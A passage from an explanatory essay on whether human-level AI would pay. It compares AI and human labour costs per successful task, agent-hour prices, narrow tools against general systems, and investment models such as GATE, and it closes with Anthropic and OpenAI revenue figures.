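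The other common objection is to multiplying the ten probabilities together. Ten steps that average 58% give a combined chance of 0.4%, but an average of 70% would give about 3%, and 80% would give 11%. If the estimates are consistently a little too low, the combined figure can therefore be many times too low, even if none of the ten looks unreasonable alone.

This bias is easy to introduce because each probability must assume that all the earlier steps have succeeded. If someone had found the algorithms for human-level AI, companies would have a strong reason to spend heavily on making it cheaper to run. A forecaster who pictures today's world when estimating the chance of low running costs will therefore give too low a figure. A long list of steps can also leave out other routes, such as starting with jobs where people are expensive to employ.

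Multiplying the probabilities is still correct if every step is necessary and each probability takes the earlier steps into account. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders meant their probabilities to do this. The objection is a reason to examine the 16% closely, but it doesn't show what the right figure is.

### Does AI have to be almost free?

Some economists think much of the talk about AI replacing workers wrongly assumes that running AI costs almost nothing. On the blog Streetwise Professor, cpirrong argues that predictions of mass replacement, whether hopeful or fearful, ignore how much AI needs in chips, buildings and power. The economist Steve Hanke, quoted by TechSpot, says businesses "will not be firing everybody and replacing them with AI" because it would cost more than hiring people, and that AI, unlike ordinary software, costs money every time it is used.

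Hanke is right that AI differs from ordinary software in what it costs to run. But running AI only has to cost less than a wage, which is much easier than costing nothing. AI can use a lot of power and equipment in total without using too much per task.

Some companies spend more on computing than on staff. Fortune (2026) quotes Bryan Catanzaro, Nvidia's vice president of applied deep learning, as saying that, for his team, "the cost of compute is far beyond the costs of the employees". This is weaker evidence for Hanke's claim than it sounds, because a deep learning team needs a lot of computing for its experiments whether or not AI does any of the staff's work.

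High AI costs can reduce employment even if no machine does the work more cheaply. Fortune reports that Meta planned to lay off about 8,000 people, partly to offset its other investments.

### The break-even rule

Employers need finished work, so the price of an hour of computing is only part of the comparison. Lee argues in *AI’s memory boom faces a costly reality check* that the decisive measure is the total cost of each successfully completed task. AI is cheaper than a person when

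(cost per attempt ÷ success rate) + checking + cost of errors < wage for the task

Suppose a task takes a person two hours at $60 an hour, or $120 in wages. An AI attempt costs $10, plus $15 for someone to spend 15 minutes checking it. The checker misses one in ten failed attempts, and each missed failure does $500 of damage before somebody finds it. The employer keeps rerunning the AI until the work is right.

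| | 90% success rate | 30% success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of attempts | 1.1 | 3.3 |
| AI attempts | $11 | $33 |
| Checking | $17 | $50 |
| Missed errors | $6 | $117 |
| Total | $33 | $200 |
| Wage for the same task | $120 | $120 |

The AI costs about a quarter as much as the person at a 90% success rate and two-thirds more at 30%. The two cost the same at a success rate of about 44%.

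Cheaper computing hardly changes this. If the AI were free, the total at a 30% success rate would still be $167, because most of the cost comes from checking and mistakes. Even free AI would have to succeed about 38% of the time to be worth using.

Trying again may not help if the AI fails because it lacks some ability. The employer could then let the AI try each task once and give the failed ones to a person. At a 90% success rate, that raises the total to $42, but with these numbers the AI still becomes worth using at a 44% success rate.

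Wages, checking costs and the damage from errors vary greatly between jobs. Software tests can check some code in seconds. A mistake in medical advice can cost far more than $500, and checking the advice may take a person almost as long as writing it. AI can therefore cost less than a person in one job and more in another, even if the wage and the AI's success rate are the same in both.

The way an AI agent (a system that works through a task in many steps) approaches a problem also affects its cost per success. Lee describes experiments by a team at KAIST, a South Korean university, with Meta's Llama 3.1 70B model. An agent that repeatedly reviewed and revised its answers used 136.5 times as much energy as an ordinary chatbot reply. Exploring several solutions at once used less than half as much energy as repeated revision and raised accuracy from 67% to 82%, so energy per correct answer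 fell by about 60% or more.

### What does an agent-hour cost?

Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimated how much work the chips made over the next two years could do. They define an agent as one continuously running session of a model like those behind the coding tools Claude Code or OpenAI Codex. Memory shipped through 2027 could support 33 to 171 million such agents at once, according to Epoch AI. Running day and night, they would work as many hours as about 140 to 700 million full-time employees.

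These figures imply a rough price per agent-hour. Li and Bye calculate that if a fifth of the computing served paying customers at current prices, it would bring in $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year. A fifth of the agents, running non-stop, would work about 58 to 300 billion hours a year. Dividing revenue by hours gives between $9 and $92 an hour, depending on which ends of the two ranges belong together.

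That range includes the $25 threshold that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders chose. The price includes the seller's profit, so the agent costs less than that to run. Anthropic, for example, had sales of $16 billion in the first half of 2026 and a cost of revenue of $2.38 billion. But these agents aren't human-level systems, and an agent-hour isn't equivalent to an hour of human work. Li and Bye note that agents can work much faster than people, but the quality of their work varies.

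Less expensive models need much less hardware. Li and Bye estimate that the same chips could run about 1.9 billion agents using the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro, 11 to 58 times as many as with frontier models. NVIDIA reports that one GB300 chip can run 57.5 agents at once in a coding test, compared with 1.4 for the older H200. A GB300 costs about $31,000, and its share of the server and network costs about the same. Spread over four years of non-stop use, the total is about $1.76 an hour, or 3 cents an hour per agent.

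That figure leaves out electricity, buildings and idle time, and it relies on a test result published by the company that sells the chip. Electricity would add little. Nvidia's figure of 61,400 agents per megawatt is about 16 watts per agent, slightly less than the 20 watts a human brain uses. On the H200, each agent used about 385 watts.

Chips have also become better at running agents than their raw speed suggests. Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that total capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, so the same amount of computing could run about 1.8 times as many agents.

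Token counts can make agents look more expensive than they are. Researchers at Stanford's Digital Economy Lab found that coding agents use 1,000 times as many tokens as ordinary code reasoning and chat, according to Quartz (2026). But agents spend much of their time rereading earlier parts of their own work, which the computer can keep in memory and reuse at a much lower price. This reused text makes up more than 85% of the tokens agents use on the marketplace OpenRouter, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode*. Using 1,000 times as many tokens therefore costs much less than 1,000 times as much, although storing the text takes scarce memory.

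The cost of a particular job is still hard to predict. In research Lee cites, the same model used up to 30 times as many tokens on one attempt at a problem as on another, and it couldn't predict how many it would need. An employer can rely on the average cost across thousands of small tasks, but not for a single large project.

### Short tasks and long ones

AI is already far cheaper than people at many short tasks with clear answers. OpenAI's o3 answered PhD-level science questions for $0.30 each, which would pay a $60-an-hour specialist for 18 seconds. GPT-5.6 Luna answers them for $0.0004 each, which would pay for about a fortieth of a second. If the specialist spent a minute checking each of Luna's answers, the checking would cost $1 per answer, 2,500 times as much as the computing.

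AI can still cost more than a person when it is working near the limit of its ability. OpenAI spent $3,000 on each ARC-AGI puzzle, enough to pay the same specialist for 50 hours, but people usually solve such puzzles in minutes.

METR's tests of 2025 models show the same pattern in software work. The agent's hourly cost here is the price of its attempt divided by the hours a skilled person needs for the task.

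| Model | Task | Cost per hour of human work |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | At its most economical length | $0.40 |
| Grok 4 | Where extra spending starts to bring little gain | $13 |
| GPT-5 | About 45 minutes | $13 |
| GPT-5 | 2 hours | $120 |
| o3 | 1.5 hours | $350 |

A larger budget lets an agent complete longer tasks, but only up to a point, and the last gains are the most expensive. These prices are also per attempt, whether or not it succeeds. At the 1.5-hour limit, an o3 attempt cost $525 and failed about half the time, so each success cost about $1,050, or about $700 per hour of human work completed, before the cost of checking the work.

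These models are old by the standards of the field. Token prices have fallen since, and newer agents can handle longer tasks, so a job probably has to be longer now before an agent costs more than a person. But longer jobs are still harder to finish without a mistake.

A simple model shows how quickly this can matter. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of getting through each hour's worth of human work without a fatal mistake. It then completes 25% of two-hour tasks and about 6% of four-hour tasks. If its attempts cost $5 per hour of human work and a person costs $60, the costs before checking are:

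| Length of task | Success rate | Agent's cost per success | Person's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 50% | $10 | $60 |
| 2 hours | 25% | $40 | $120 |
| 4 hours | 6.25% | $320 | $240 |
| 8 hours | 0.4% | $10,240 | $480 |

The agent is cheaper than a person for tasks of up to about 3.6 hours. Making its computing ten times cheaper raises that limit only to 6.9 hours. Doubling the length of task it can complete half the time, to two hours, raises the limit slightly more, to 7.2 hours, with no change in the price of computing.

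Real agents don't have to start again after every mistake. An employer can divide an eight-hour job into eight parts and have someone check each part before the next begins. At the same success rate and price, the agent's work would then cost $80 instead of $10,240. Each part would take two attempts on average, so there would be 16 checks, which would cost $240 at $15 each. The total would be $320, compared with $480 for the person. This works for jobs such as software development, where tests can show whether each part is right. It is much harder for a research project or a legal strategy, where an early mistake may not become apparent until the end.

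## Do cheaper narrow tools leave no market for general systems?

A general system has to compete with other software as well as with people. A company that wants to automate one task can buy a tool made for that task alone. If enough companies do so, the developer of a general system may have too few customers left to recover its costs.

### The case for specialised software

In *Is Software Generality Overrated?*, Hanson (1997) raised this possibility just after Deep Blue, a narrow program, beat Kasparov at chess. He wondered how long the drawbacks of generality might delay software with a person's range of abilities. Software that does many things runs more slowly and takes longer to write, test and maintain. Programmers would also have to write down the common sense that people already have. The benefits of generality looked smaller to him, because many people spend their working days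 on one narrow task and never use most of their abilities.

Hanson suggested that people might keep doing the general reasoning and leave routine work to computers. That division of work could then shift slowly, because people also get better at general tasks, including using computers. If somebody found a way to speed up human brains soon enough, general software might never displace people.

*Practical/economic reasons why companies might not want to build AGI systems* adds opportunity cost, which is what a company gives up by spending money on a general system. According to the post, most firms should hire people for work such as planning and buy machines for work such as large-scale image recognition. Separate tools are easier to test, and they are also easier to develop because three teams can build three tools independently and improving one can't damage the others.

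Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) gave the most developed account of how narrow tools could take the place of a general system. He expected AI to grow into a wide range of services with limited jobs, which developers would combine for larger tasks. A self-driving car that talks to its passengers, for example, has separate parts for vision, planning and speech. No single service needs every ability, so he saw little practical reason to put them all into one agent. Focused systems can also share what they learn. If a million cars pool their driving experience, the training cost per car is a millionth of the total, and copying the skill to another car costs no more than a download.

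Drexler was mainly arguing against one kind of general system, an autonomous agent that improves itself and pursues goals in the world. His claim that such agents "offer no compelling value" therefore doesn't mean that general models have no market. A language model that answers questions for thousands of companies could be one of the services he describes.

Two investors have made a simpler version of the argument. *Alchemy doesn’t scale*, published by an investment firm's Air Street Press, compares a powerful general model to a Ferrari in a crowded city, whose owner pays for speed they can never use. In *The Real Value of AI Isn’t General Intelligence*, the venture capitalist Barnes (2024) writes that a manufacturer doesn't need the AI that controls its robot arms to be able to write poetry. He expects a small market for general intelligence and advises founders to build specialised products.

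These are investors' opinions about where start-ups can make money. The comparison with a car is misleading because a Ferrari buyer pays for the whole car, while customers of a general model pay for each use and share the development cost with all its other customers, including those who want it to write poetry.

Foresight Institute's *Early retirement*, an older forecast, predicted that narrow tools would lead only temporarily. In the early 2020s, the great majority of AIs would be cheap and narrow, while systems that could learn new concepts would cost more. As computing got cheaper, the value of extra intelligence would overtake its cost, and by 2030 most AIs would be more intelligent than most people.

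### When is each cheaper?

Drexler acknowledged the criticism that many separate systems could be expensive to develop. Whether they cost more than one general system depends on how many tasks there are and how often each comes up.

Suppose that customers want software for n tasks, and that each task comes up u times during the software's life. A narrow tool costs F to build and maintain, plus r per use. A general system costs G to develop, A to adapt to each task, and R per use. The totals are

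narrow tools = n × (F + u × r)

general system = G + n × (A + u × R)

and the general system is cheaper when

n × [F − A − u × (R − r)] > G

The expression in square brackets is what the general system saves on each task. Customers save F − A because they don't need a separate tool, but they pay R − r more for every use. If a task comes up often enough, the extra running cost exceeds the saving, and the general system is more expensive however many such tasks there are.

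In *Beyond AI Exposure*, Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024) estimated the engineering cost of a narrow computer vision tool, meaning software that recognises things in images, at $1.765 million to set up and $242,840 a year to maintain. That is about $3 million over the five years they expected a tool to last, before the cost of data and computing. The figures come from a single earlier project, so other tools could cost much more or less. They also estimated about $0.8 million over five years for a bare-bones version, where an existing general model can almost do the job and a small team only has to set it up.

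The table uses $3 million for F and $0.8 million for A. It also assumes that the general system costs $1 billion to develop and one cent per use to run, and that each task comes up 50 million times in five years. A narrow tool costs close to nothing to run, since by Svanberg and colleagues' figures the computing for one image costs less than a millionth of a cent.

| Cost over five years | 10 tasks | 1,000 tasks |
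|---|---|---|
| Narrow tools, $3 million each | $30 million | $3 billion |
| General system: development | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| General system: adaptation, $0.8 million per task | $8 million | $0.8 billion |
| General system: use, $0.5 million per task | $5 million | $0.5 billion |
| General system: total | $1.013 billion | $2.3 billion |

For 10 tasks, the narrow tools cost about 3% as much as the general system. The two cost the same at 588 tasks, and at 1,000 the general system is about a quarter cheaper. But any task that comes up more than about 120,000 times a day is still cheaper to do with its own tool, even if the general system already exists.

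The 588 tasks can belong to different customers. If the developer sells to customers with 1,000 tasks between them, it can recover its $1 billion by adding two cents to the price of each use. A customer with a single task then pays $2.3 million over five years, compared with $3 million for its own tool. If the developer attracts only 10 tasks, it has to add $2 per use, and nobody will buy. Companies can also share narrow tools, but that doesn't change the table, which already counts each tool only once.

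The crowding-out argument is strongest if the narrow tools come first. Suppose companies already have tools for 500 of the 1,000 tasks. They can't recover the setup cost, so they compare the general system with maintenance alone, which costs about $1.2 million per task over five years. The general system costs $1.3 million per task even if the developer charges nothing toward its own $1 billion, so they keep their tools. That leaves 500 tasks, fewer than the 588 the developer needs, so nobody builds the general system.

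This result doesn't last if general systems keep getting cheaper to run. If the cost per use fell tenfold, which took about a year on the benchmarks Epoch AI followed, 465 tasks would repay the $1 billion. The existing tools also last only about five years, and their owners then have to choose again.

### How many tasks repay their own tool?

Svanberg and colleagues estimated how much human work a company could profitably replace with its own vision tool. They identified 414 visual tasks in American businesses, such as inspecting products for defects. They asked people familiar with each task how accurate a worker must be, estimated the cost of an equally accurate system, and compared this with the wages companies pay for the task.

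Many tools cost more than they save. In a small bakery, for example, five bakers earn $48,000 each and spend about 6% of their time checking the quality of ingredients. A tool that did all the checking would save about $14,000 a year, far less than it would cost to maintain.

Across all businesses, tools were worth building for tasks that made up only 23% of the wages paid for vision work. Even a company with 5,000 employees, larger than 99.9% of American firms, could profitably automate less than a tenth of its vision work. If data and computing were free and engineering were kept to a bare minimum, the estimated share for all businesses would rise to 49%.

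The study compares narrow tools with people and doesn't test general systems. But it weakens the claim that narrow tools would take most of the money, because more than half the wages would still go to people even under the lowest cost assumptions. The remaining work is split into pieces too small to justify separate engineering projects. A general system could do some of it if customers needed almost no setup. For example, a baker who could check flour with a phone would benefit from buying the system at any price below $14,000 a year.

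Narrow tools could also reach more of this work if a software company built one tool per task and sold it to every business in the country. Vision tools would then be worth building for tasks that account for 88% of the wages. Svanberg and colleagues doubted that this would happen soon. A system that finds broken bones in X-rays may not find cancer in ultrasound images, even though a list of occupations describes both tasks as reading scans. Companies may refuse to share the images needed for training, and persuading thousands of them to buy is expensive. The seller of a general system has the same difficulties with data and sales, but each customer may use the system for many tasks.

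A newer study from the same MIT group, *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026), also finds that sharing tools makes a large difference. Its model assumes that companies can automate part of a task and leave the rest to people. When each firm had to build its own tools, 10.8% of the wages for vision tasks were worth automating. The share rose to 96.7% when firms in the same industry group shared a tool for each task, and to 99.6% when the whole economy did. The difference between 10.8% and the earlier 23% doesn't show a trend, because the two studies use different models.

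Li and colleagues conclude that partial automation is often cheapest in the long run, because the last improvements in accuracy cost the most. Their results support this mainly for tools that a single firm pays for, where partial automation accounts for 8.4 of the 10.8 percentage points. When the whole economy shares each tool, full automation is cheapest for 95.8% of the wages. They call this case an upper limit, since it assumes that one tool can serve every business that does the same task.

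Neither study can show what happens outside vision tasks, which account for at most a few per cent of American wages. But both show that a tool's cost per user depends heavily on how many people share it. A narrow tool can gain users only from companies that do the same task, while a general system can also gain them from companies that do other tasks.

### Skills that tasks have in common

Most narrow tools already rely on general models, although the table treats each tool as a separate investment. Svanberg and colleagues assumed that a company starts with a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data that others can adapt. Their $3 million pays for specialising that model. Narrow tools would be more expensive if every company had to train its tool from scratch to recognise edges, shadows and objects.

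Svanberg and colleagues thought that language skills carry over between tasks better than vision skills. One possible reason is that the available text covers more of what people write than the available images cover of what they see. Another possible reason is that language models learn better from unlabelled data than vision models do. Most users would still need to add specialised knowledge, such as details of a company's products.

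Drexler was more sceptical about sharing. Developers had struggled to transfer skills even between similar video games, so he saw little advantage in training one system to both drive and make conversation. Single language models have since learned to translate, write code and answer science questions, which suggests he underestimated how much text-based tasks have in common. But he expected separate systems to share parts. For example, a driving system rarely encounters children chasing a ball onto a road, but it could use a model of human behaviour trained on data from playgrounds.

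Developers also avoided the cost of writing down all of common sense, which worried Hanson in 1997, because language models learned much of it from text. *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) describes a similar change across AI research. In chess, Go, speech recognition and vision, researchers first tried to build in human knowledge of the subject, but methods based on search or learning, which improve as computing gets cheaper, eventually did better.

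Sutton's essay is about general methods, so it does not show that general systems will beat narrow tools. Deep Blue used search, a general method, to examine enormous numbers of chess positions, but it could only play chess. Its match against Kasparov could therefore support both Sutton's lesson and Hanson's doubts about generality. Better general methods can also make narrow tools cheaper, because engineers can use the same training program for many tools and change only the data.

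### Joining the tools together

Most jobs consist of several tasks that depend on one another. To replace a customer's broken part, a company has to read the complaint, identify the part in a photograph, check the stock and write a reply. If it uses a separate tool for each step, somebody has to make sure each tool can use the previous one's results. If each of the four tools is right 95% of the time and a mistake at any step spoils the result, the company handles 81% of complaints correctly.

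The number of possible connections can also grow quickly, from 45 pairs among ten tools to almost 500,000 among 1,000. Real systems need far fewer, because engineers can agree on a common format or use one program to coordinate the others. Drexler's model includes such a coordinating service. But this program has to interpret what the customer wants and account for what every tool can do, so it may have to be quite general itself.

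A company can also employ people to connect the tools, but they may slow the work down. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay by the writer Gwern, explains this with Amdahl's law, a rule from computing. If a person's decisions take up half the time in a process, even infinitely fast software can only double the speed of the process. As software improves, a company therefore gains more by removing the person. Gwern adds that customers usually want a result, such as being at their destination, rather than directions for getting there.

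People became less useful in "advanced chess", for example, where a person and a computer play as a team. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves. Later the computer chose them, and by about 2007 teams were increasingly losing because of human mistakes, including clicks on the wrong square.

Gwern's argument favours agents, which act without waiting for approval, over tools that only give advice. Whether software should be narrow or general is a separate question. A program that trades shares by itself, for example, is a narrow agent. The essay's strongest claim is that an agent can always match a tool, since it can choose not to act. This assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting helps, and it leaves out the cost of training and running the agent.

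Using people to connect narrow tools is expensive. A company that wants to replace those people has to join the tools in some other way or use a system that can do several of the steps. Ordinary software can join the tools cheaply if the steps are the same every time, but a general system has a larger advantage if they change from one case to the next.

### Where do specialised systems still lead?

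Medicine provides one direct but old comparison. Air Street Press reports that Microsoft tested GPT-4 on medical examinations and found that, even without specially written prompts, it did better than models fine-tuned on medical knowledge, such as Google's Med-PaLM. Google's later Med-PaLM 2 beat GPT-4 only narrowly on a collection of medical questions.

Air Street Press answers that an examination tests only part of what a doctor does. Google's team also used detailed human evaluation and tried to provoke errors, and a hospital would want such checks before using any model. That is a good reason not to treat examination scores as proof of clinical skill. But a general model can go through the same checks, so the need for specialised testing does not show that medical software needs a specialised model.

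The case for specialised systems is stronger where the necessary data are private. One manufacturer in Svanberg and colleagues' research wanted to identify its parts from customers' photographs of broken ones. The developer of a general model is unlikely to have enough labelled pictures of those parts. Svanberg and colleagues also expected general models to improve more slowly as training costs rose. That was a reasonable worry about vision models, but developers of language models, at least, kept paying the higher costs, and their models kept improving.

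In 2024, Air Street Press also saw specialised models ahead in robotics and vehicles, though that evidence is now two years old. General models had trouble adapting to unexpected physical situations in real time, so companies in these fields built their own models from several kinds of data. A robot's software also has to react quickly, which favours a small model running close to the machine.

Narrow tools are best suited to simple, high-volume tasks. Li and colleagues note that most industrial vision tasks are choices between two categories, such as whether a product has a defect. They estimate that a small training effort would replace about 80% of the human work in such a task, but only 35% if the tool had to choose among 500 categories. A larger effort, with four times the data and a model 20 times the size, raises these figures to 91% and 75%. The larger model still has only 5 million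 parameters, compared with billions in a language model.

Small specialised models can also outperform general ones at some language tasks. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025) cites an 8-billion-parameter Salesforce model that was better at calling other software than GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, both of which are now old. The paper also cites opposing evidence that, among models of the same generation, larger ones tend to do better even on specialised tasks.

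The evidence from how companies use AI is more mixed than the evidence from these tests. The forum post says that most companies that use machine learning rely on simple models. But the paper on small language models acknowledges that a typical AI agent sends even simple requests to one large general model in the cloud. Anthropic, which mainly sells general models, has billions of dollars in sales. Narrow tools may still do more of the world's automated work, but general systems clearly have a market.

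### General systems now produce cheap tools

*Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* argues that developers should stop sending everything to a large model. It defines a small language model as one that runs fast enough on an ordinary consumer device, which in 2025 meant most models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. Running a model with 7 billion parameters costs 10 to 30 times less than running one with 70 to 175 billion. Developers can also retrain a small model for a particular job in a few hours of chip time.

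The paper's main reason is that agents use only a small part of a large model's abilities. Much of their work is repeated steps, such as extracting a date or writing a command in a fixed format. A small model that has learned one format may even be more reliable than a large one, because it is less likely to answer in another format.

Many small language models are general systems, though less capable than large ones, because they can answer questions, write code and follow instructions without being rebuilt for each task. They become narrow tools when a developer trains them for one job.

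Large models often help with that training. DeepSeek, for example, distilled its R1 model into a series of small reasoning models. The paper on small language models suggests that companies do this routinely. A company would first use a large model for every step of a task and record the requests and answers. Once a step had come up often enough, engineers would train a small model on those records to take over the step.

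This makes the general system less competitive for common tasks. Suppose distillation cuts the cost of a narrow tool in the earlier example from $3 million to $1 million. The narrow tool would then be cheaper for any task that comes up more than about 11,000 times a day, down from 120,000. The developer of the general system could lose many of its most frequent tasks to tools distilled from its own model.

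But the narrow tools then depend on someone having built the general system. Without it, engineers would have to collect examples from people, and they would have no cheap way to handle a task until they had enough records to train a tool. Distillation therefore hurts the developer's profits by making it harder to keep customers, but it does not make general systems unnecessary.

Companies can also combine the two kinds of system by using a router, which sends each request to the cheapest model likely to handle it. *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025), a survey, recommends small models as the default and large ones for complex reasoning, sensitive judgements and very long documents. If a small model handles 90% of requests at a twentieth of the large model's cost per request, a company's bill is about 85% lower than if it used the large model for everything. The large model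 handles the other 10% of requests but still accounts for about 69% of the reduced bill.

The share of requests that go to small models is therefore a poor measure of the market for large ones. The large model's revenue from this company still falls by 90%, unless the lower price leads the company to automate more work. Routing also depends on recognising difficult requests. If the router sends a hard legal question to the small model, a wrong answer can easily cost more than the company saved.

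### Could a collection of narrow tools be human-level AI?

Since human-level AI can be a set of systems, a large enough collection of narrow tools would qualify. Drexler made a similar point about his model of comprehensive AI services, writing that "comprehensive" in effect means the same as "general" in "artificial general intelligence".

The engineering cost of such a collection may be lower than it sounds. The American government's O*NET database, which describes what people do in each occupation, lists 19,265 tasks. At $3 million each, tools for all of them would cost about $58 billion, a little over twice what Anthropic spent on computing from the start of 2025 to September 2026. Li and colleagues count 73,308 smaller activities in a similar version of the database. At the same price per tool, covering those would cost about $220 billion.

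These rough figures are probably too low. They assume that engineers know how to build every tool, that each would cost as much as a vision project, and that one version would suit every employer. If each of the 19,265 tasks needed a hundred versions, the cost would be about $5.8 trillion. But the lists also include physical work, which human-level AI doesn't have to do.

The collection would also have to keep up as work changes. Companies introduce new products and rules, and people invent jobs that no database lists. Drexler answered that the services must include one that develops new services. If people did that work instead, the collection might still count as human-level AI, because building tools would be only a small part of all mental work. If software did it, the program would have to understand an unfamiliar task, design a tool, test it and connect it to the others. A program that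 could do this for any kind of work would itself be a general system.

A smaller collection of tools could still leave enough work to pay for a general system. The vision studies suggest that the remaining work can be worth a lot in total even when no single task justifies its own tool. Some people would also build a general system without a commercial reason. Drexler thought that autonomous general agents would add little practical value, but he still expected people to build them unless somebody actively prevented it, because so many wanted to.

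## Would the return justify the price?

Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, put the total pay of the world's workers at about $50 trillion a year. Even a very expensive AI project looks small by comparison. Cotra's method, updated with recent growth rates, suggested a total development cost of $300 billion to $1.1 trillion around 2030, which is what the world's workers earn in two to eight days.

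Suppose that a project costs $1 trillion, that half of the world's pay is for mental work, and that success would bring the builder all the pay for mental work for ten years. The benefit would be $250 trillion. Any chance of success above 0.4% would justify the attempt, because 0.4% of $250 trillion is $1 trillion.

### What could the builder keep?

No builder could collect that much. Each row of the table makes the example more realistic and keeps the assumptions of the rows above it. The numbers are only illustrations.

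| Assumption | Benefit to the builder | Chance needed to justify $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| All pay for mental work, for ten years | $250 trillion | 0.4% |
| AI does only a fifth of that work | $50 trillion | 2% |
| Customers pay half the old wage | $25 trillion | 4% |
| Running and selling the system take 60% of revenue | $10 trillion | 10% |
| Rivals take two-thirds of the market | $3.3 trillion | 30% |
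| Taxes take a quarter of the profit | $2.5 trillion | 40% |
| Profits arrive 6 to 15 years after the spending, and investors want 10% a year | $0.95 trillion | more than 100% |

By the last row, the project loses money even if success is certain. A $300 billion project would still be worth attempting at a 31% chance of success, and a $100 billion project at about 10%. Other guesses change the result a lot. If AI did half of all mental work instead of a fifth, the $1 trillion project would need a 42% chance. The size of the world's wage bill is therefore not enough to determine whether the project would pay, which depends mostly on how much of the value the builder can keep.

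The builder's calculation also leaves out harm to other people. In a review of the GATE model, the economist Ben Golub says the people who direct AI research don't take into account dangers such as loss of control over weapons, biological hazards and political instability. If a project had a 1% chance of causing $100 trillion in damage, the expected harm would be $1 trillion, equal to the cost of the project. But a company can lose only what it owns, so most of that harm would not affect its decision.

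A government would calculate the return differently. It could count taxes and customers' savings as benefits, and it would have more reason to count the harm and lost wages against the project. A project can therefore be a bad investment for a company but a good one for a country, or the reverse.

### Why GATE's answer is so large

*GATE* models how much the world would invest in AI if one decision-maker counted the benefits to everybody. According to Potlogea and Ho, its default settings give a best investment for 2025 of $25 trillion, or 24% of world output. OpenAI's Stargate project, one of the largest that companies had announced, is a $500 billion commitment.

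The decision-maker is an imaginary planner who runs the world economy for the benefit of a typical household. Each year the planner divides output among consumption, AI chips, ordinary capital (such as factories), and research into better chips and algorithms. More chips and better algorithms allow larger training runs, which increase the share of tasks that AI can do. The planner uses the chips left over from training to run "digital workers" that do those tasks alongside people. Their work raises output, which leaves more to invest. A program then searches for the spending path that gives the household the most valuable consumption over time, counting later consumption for less.

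The planner spends heavily at the start because full automation would be worth so much each year. If automation would add $50 trillion a year to output, and spending an extra $25 trillion now would bring it forward by one year, the planner would gain twice what it spent, before discounting for the wait.

Potlogea and Ho tested how much the result depends on two assumptions. They first made the planner act as if research were only a tenth as effective as it is, to imitate companies that can't keep most of the benefit of their discoveries. Investment in 2025 barely changed. When they then added a 50% chance that AI could never do more than 30% of tasks, investment fell to about 15% of world output, still around $15 trillion.

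Doubts about whether AI will work therefore explain only part of the gap between the model and actual investment. But the tests left other favourable assumptions in place. The planner still expects that enough computing will achieve full automation if it is possible, and that AI can replace people in physical work without robots. The reduced benefit also applies only to research on chips and algorithms, not to training runs, although rivals can often copy part of what a training run achieves.

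Epoch AI itself called the immediate jump in investment unrealistic when it announced *GATE*, and advised against reading the results as precise predictions. The model also predicts that the world economy will grow 23% in 2027, a rate that Empiricrafting's *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics* describes as astonishing. Potlogea and Ho consider it extremely unlikely too.

Golub admired the model but thought that some of its main conclusions might not hold under a more realistic account of how people and AI work together. GATE uses one fixed number for how much the tasks that AI does depend on the tasks that people still do, but an AI that first helps an experienced employee may later replace that employee. He also wanted the model to include taxes and subsidies. He noted that sufficiently complete and competitive markets would produce the same investment as the planner, apart from the effect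 of research benefits that spill over to others, so the planner is a reasonable starting point.

Other critics think GATE is too cautious. It leaves out progress in technologies other than AI, and it has no scenario in which AI rapidly improves its own software without more chips. Potlogea and Ho conclude that the world is probably investing too little, though they would weigh this against the possible harm. They also acknowledge that investors may expect regulation or heavy taxes, or may see something that is missing from the model.

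GATE makes a good case that human-level AI would be worth a great deal to the world, but it is much weaker evidence about the return a company would earn. It also assumes that enough computing power can automate every task, which many sceptics doubt.

### Would the money go to the developer?

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) examines who would receive the income in an economy where AI can do every kind of work and computing keeps growing. As in Hanson's model, the cost of having computers do the same work eventually limits wages. Wages don't fall to zero, because people's work still saves computing, and on average they are higher than before. But output grows with the supply of computing while wages don't, so workers' share of income shrinks towards zero and nearly all income goes to the owners of computing.

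That would be an enormous return, but the company that developed the system might not receive it. Restrepo treats human-level AI as a method for turning computing power into work. In his competitive economy, workers and owners of computing power are paid what their labor and computing add to output. These payments use up all the income, leaving none for whoever discovered the method. A developer could still profit by owning chips. It could also charge for the method if it kept the details secret, but the model doesn't include that possibility.

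Restrepo's conclusion is about the long run. He puts the world's current computing capacity at about 10^21 FLOP/s. At 10^15 FLOP/s per brain, the low end of the range he uses, eight billion people have the equivalent of 8,000 times that capacity. He discloses that he sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council.

### What do Anthropic and OpenAI earn?

Anthropic's revenue was $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026, 14 times as much as a year earlier, but its operating costs exceeded revenue by $693 million. It made its first operating profit in the second quarter, but Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that it then returned to a loss.

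| 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, second quarter | $11.56 billion | about $6.7 billion |
| Revenue, third quarter | $16.96 billion | about $10 billion |
| Operating result, second quarter | $974 million profit | $10.1 billion loss |
| Operating result, third quarter | $567 million loss | $10.9 billion loss |
| Adjusted operating margin, second quarter | about 19% | −150% |
| Adjusted operating margin, third quarter | about 15% | −109% |

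Anthropic's figures come from its filing. OpenAI's come from investor documents that the Wall Street Journal saw, as Jin reports in *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion*. The operating results in the table are not quite comparable. OpenAI's losses equal its revenue multiplied by its adjusted margin, so they seem to leave out some expenses. On its own adjusted basis, Anthropic made a third-quarter profit of about $2.5 billion.

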